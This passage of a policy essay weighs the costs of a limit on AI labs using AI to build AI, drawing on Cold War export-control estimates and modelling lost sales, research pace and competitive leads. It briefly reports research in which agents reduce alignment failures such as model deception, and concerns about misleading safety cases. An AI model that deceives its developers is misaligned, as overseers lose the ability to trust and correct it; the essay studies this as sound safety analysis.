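But there are also reasons to think the total is too high. Workers and factories that do not make exports can often make something else, so the country loses less than the value of the missing sales. The Congressional Research Service (2000) makes this point about such estimates in general. It cites a range of $500 million to $14 billion for the yearly loss before 2000, which is too wide to show much about the size of the loss. Finan's total also seems to count some money twice. It adds research spending and profits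 to the lost sales, even though companies would have paid for the research out of those sales and earned the profits on them. Without these two items the total would be $8.3 billion, although part of each came from sales by foreign subsidiaries, which the sales figures leave out, so that part was not counted twice.

Supporters of controls compared such costs with the price of countering stolen technology. Heritage Foundation's *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest* cites a 1985 Pentagon estimate that Soviet acquisition of Western technology cost Western defence budgets $20–50 billion a year. But this estimate measures the damage that occurred despite the controls, not the damage they prevented. Controls that cost $9.3 billion would have paid for themselves if they had prevented at least that much damage, and nobody knew whether they had. By contrast, *Export Controls Industrial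 Policy in Reverse* argues that refusing a licence does not keep a product out of circulation and only denies the business to American producers.

Finan's most useful finding for AI is that refused licenses accounted for only about 5% of the controls' total cost. Companies lost far more business with Western customers who could legally buy from them but found American suppliers slow, complicated or unpredictable. About 94% of licensed trade was in goods of low or medium military importance, for which customers could often find another supplier, so the largest losses came from controls that did the least for security.

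In 1991, as the Soviet bloc was breaking up, a second National Academies panel recommended moving from refusing most sensitive sales to the East towards approving civilian sales whose use officials could verify. It also wanted governments to pay more attention to the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

### Lost sales and slower progress

Finan found that companies lost about $12 of sales to Western customers for every dollar of sales that officials refused. A use limit on AI could follow the same pattern, with most of the lost business coming from people nobody meant to restrict. An engineer whose ordinary code triggers a classifier twice in a week may move to a competitor's model for all work, not just the blocked task. Anthropic's original estimate that its restriction would affect 0.03% of traffic is therefore a poor guide to lost sales. The ratio of lost sales to refused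 sales could be very different for AI, but it would probably also depend on how predictable the rules were and how easily customers could find a substitute.

Slower progress would probably do more harm than lost sales. By the rough estimate given earlier, Anthropic would move at 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, instead of 2 times. A one-year limit would therefore leave it 0.8 years of progress behind, measured at the old pace. Back at twice the old pace, it would need 0.4 years, or about five months, to make up that progress, and anything that depended on more capable models would be delayed by the same amount.

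In medicine, the limit could lead to deaths by delaying new drugs. Suppose a future model helps to discover a drug that saves 100,000 people a year. If the limit delays the drug by five months, about 40,000 people die who would otherwise have been saved. But biologists could still use existing models, and clinical trials would take no longer than before. The delay would cause fewer deaths if hospitals and regulators were already struggling to test the drugs researchers had found. The limit would also postpone any harm from more capable models, which is the main reason people support it.

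The harm to competition depends on who is exempt. At the same two paces, an exempt laboratory would gain almost ten months a year on competitors subject to the limit. It could use that lead to charge more for its models or enter its customers' markets. Governments might also come to depend on a single company for their most capable systems, which would make the exemption harder to withdraw.

### Safety research that a broad limit would stop

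AI also does some of the research on making AI safe. In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents tried to reduce ten known alignment failures, such as deception, where a model behaves in ways its developers don't intend. The agents developed methods, tested them on a benchmark for each failure and used the results to improve their next attempt. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks.

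In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents' best methods reduced all ten failures without making the models less capable, and outperformed the human researchers' methods. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the safety gap, compared with 20% for the human researchers. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting the agents with human ideas did not improve their results.

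The comparison somewhat favours the agents, since eight hours is short for a research project. The failures were also well understood and had benchmarks that showed whether a method worked. People who worry about losing control of AI are more concerned about failures that nobody knows how to measure.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that handing alignment research to AI could produce "catastrophically misleading safety cases". A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The paper argues that researchers could come to believe a dangerous model is safe even if no agent deliberately sabotages the work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith explains why people might want to automate this research anyway. Learning to build superintelligence safely could require a huge amount of difficult work in a short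 time, and human researchers are slow and scarce.

A limit's effect on safety depends on how it changes the pace of safety research relative to capabilities research. In the invented example below, AI raises the pace of both from 1.2 to 2.

| What the limit covers | Pace of capability research | Pace of safety research | Safety progress per year of capability progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 | 1 year |
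| All AI research | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 year |
| Capability research only | 1.2 | 2 | 1.7 years |

A limit on all AI research would give safety researchers more time before a given capability arrived, but they would have made no more progress by then. Exempting safety research would let them make two-thirds more. The exemption would also be an obvious loophole, because agents that train a model to stop deceiving people use much the same tools as agents that train it to write better code. Officials could reduce this risk by exempting particular projects, such as work on the ten failures in Anthropic's experiment, instead of anything a laboratory calls safety research.

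### What the extra time could buy

Some safeguards depend on legislators, courts and outside evaluators, who do not work faster when AI research speeds up. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks. If the company had been progressing at twice its old rate, it would have made 22 weeks' worth of progress at the old rate in that time, and the models METR first examined could have been well out of date by the end. At 1.2 times the old rate, it would have made about 13 weeks' worth. Even a broad limit would help these safeguards keep up.

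The value of a delay also depends on how soon the danger arrives. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predict that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. They think companies are not on track to make such a system safe, and they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If their forecast is right, five months would be a large part of the time remaining.

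Their forecast changed quickly, however. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance that progress would be as fast in November 2026 as they now think it is. They have not settled why the model was wrong, which is a reason to be cautious about the new forecast, though the model's error was to underestimate the speed of progress.

A delay is useful only if people spend it on safety. METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capability and safety research, but Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic ended the check before METR had reached a conclusion. Outsiders therefore have little idea how much of a delay would go to safety. A government could attach conditions to a limit, such as a minimum share of computing power for safety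 research, but it would need the kind of data that METR did not get.

### How quickly a leader could lose its lead

If a limit constrains only the leading laboratory, its competitors narrow its lead. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace is 2 and that AI is responsible for 80% of the acceleration, which again gives a pace of 1.2 under the limit. Lifland and colleagues express the same estimate as an AI-driven speedup of 1.7, roughly 2 divided by 1.2.

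Suppose the leader is six months ahead, measured in progress at the old rate, and a rival keeps moving at 1.5 times that rate. Without a limit, the leader gains half a month every month and is a year ahead after 12 months. Under the limit, its lead shrinks by 0.3 months every month, falling to 2.4 months after a year and disappearing after 20 months.

The result depends heavily on the two figures from METR. The table varies these figures while keeping the rival's pace at 1.5. The leader's paces of 1.3 and 3 come from METR's range of uncertainty.

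| Leader's pace with AI | AI's share of the acceleration | Leader's pace under the limit | What happens to a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.2 | Gone after 20 months |
| 2 | 50% | 1.5 | Stays the same |
| 2 | 40% | 1.6 | Grows slowly |
| 1.3 | 80% | 1.06 | Gone after 14 months |
| 3 | 80% | 1.4 | Gone after five years |

In the fourth row the leader would lose its lead after 30 months even without a limit, because the rival is already faster.

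AI's share of the acceleration is probably the weakest figure. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the share is below 50%. METR ruled out the possibility that faster growth in training compute caused the acceleration, but laboratories also use chips to test ideas. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments, and those chips would explain part of the acceleration.

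Tadepalli uses a model from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to:

labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

Suppose AI doubles the effective amount of labour and the company doubles its research chips to match. The pace of progress then doubles. AI alone would have raised the pace from 1 to 2^0.55, or 1.46, which is 46% of the gain. But if the company then lost the AI and kept the chips, its pace would fall from 2 to 2^0.45, or 1.37, losing 63% of the gain. The percentages differ because researchers and chips make each other more useful.

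A use limit takes away the AI but not the chips, so 63% is the relevant figure. In this simplified example, where better software is the only source of progress, the rival would need almost four years to close a six-month gap. Tadepalli concludes that the evidence favours restricting the computing power used for research, which would slow both people and AI systems.

The rival's pace of 1.5 is an assumption, since no outside group has studied another laboratory as closely as METR studied Anthropic. The rival might slow down as it caught up, because it would have fewer of the leader's ideas left to copy. It might also speed up as its own models improved.

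The calculation also assumes that every pace stays constant, although AI's contribution has been growing. If it keeps growing, a limit will set the leader back more each month, because unrestricted rivals will accelerate while the leader does not. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress, and that a shortage of chips did not prevent this. This counts against the view that extra labour is almost useless without extra chips. But Davidson thinks chips could still become a bottleneck later. Rivals would then gain less from using AI, and the leader would lose less by giving it up.

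A leader could also lose its advantage even without a limit on using AI to build AI. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American laboratory soon trained a model that could replace its researchers, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. Until laboratories can prevent such thefts, moving faster may advance their rivals almost as much as themselves.
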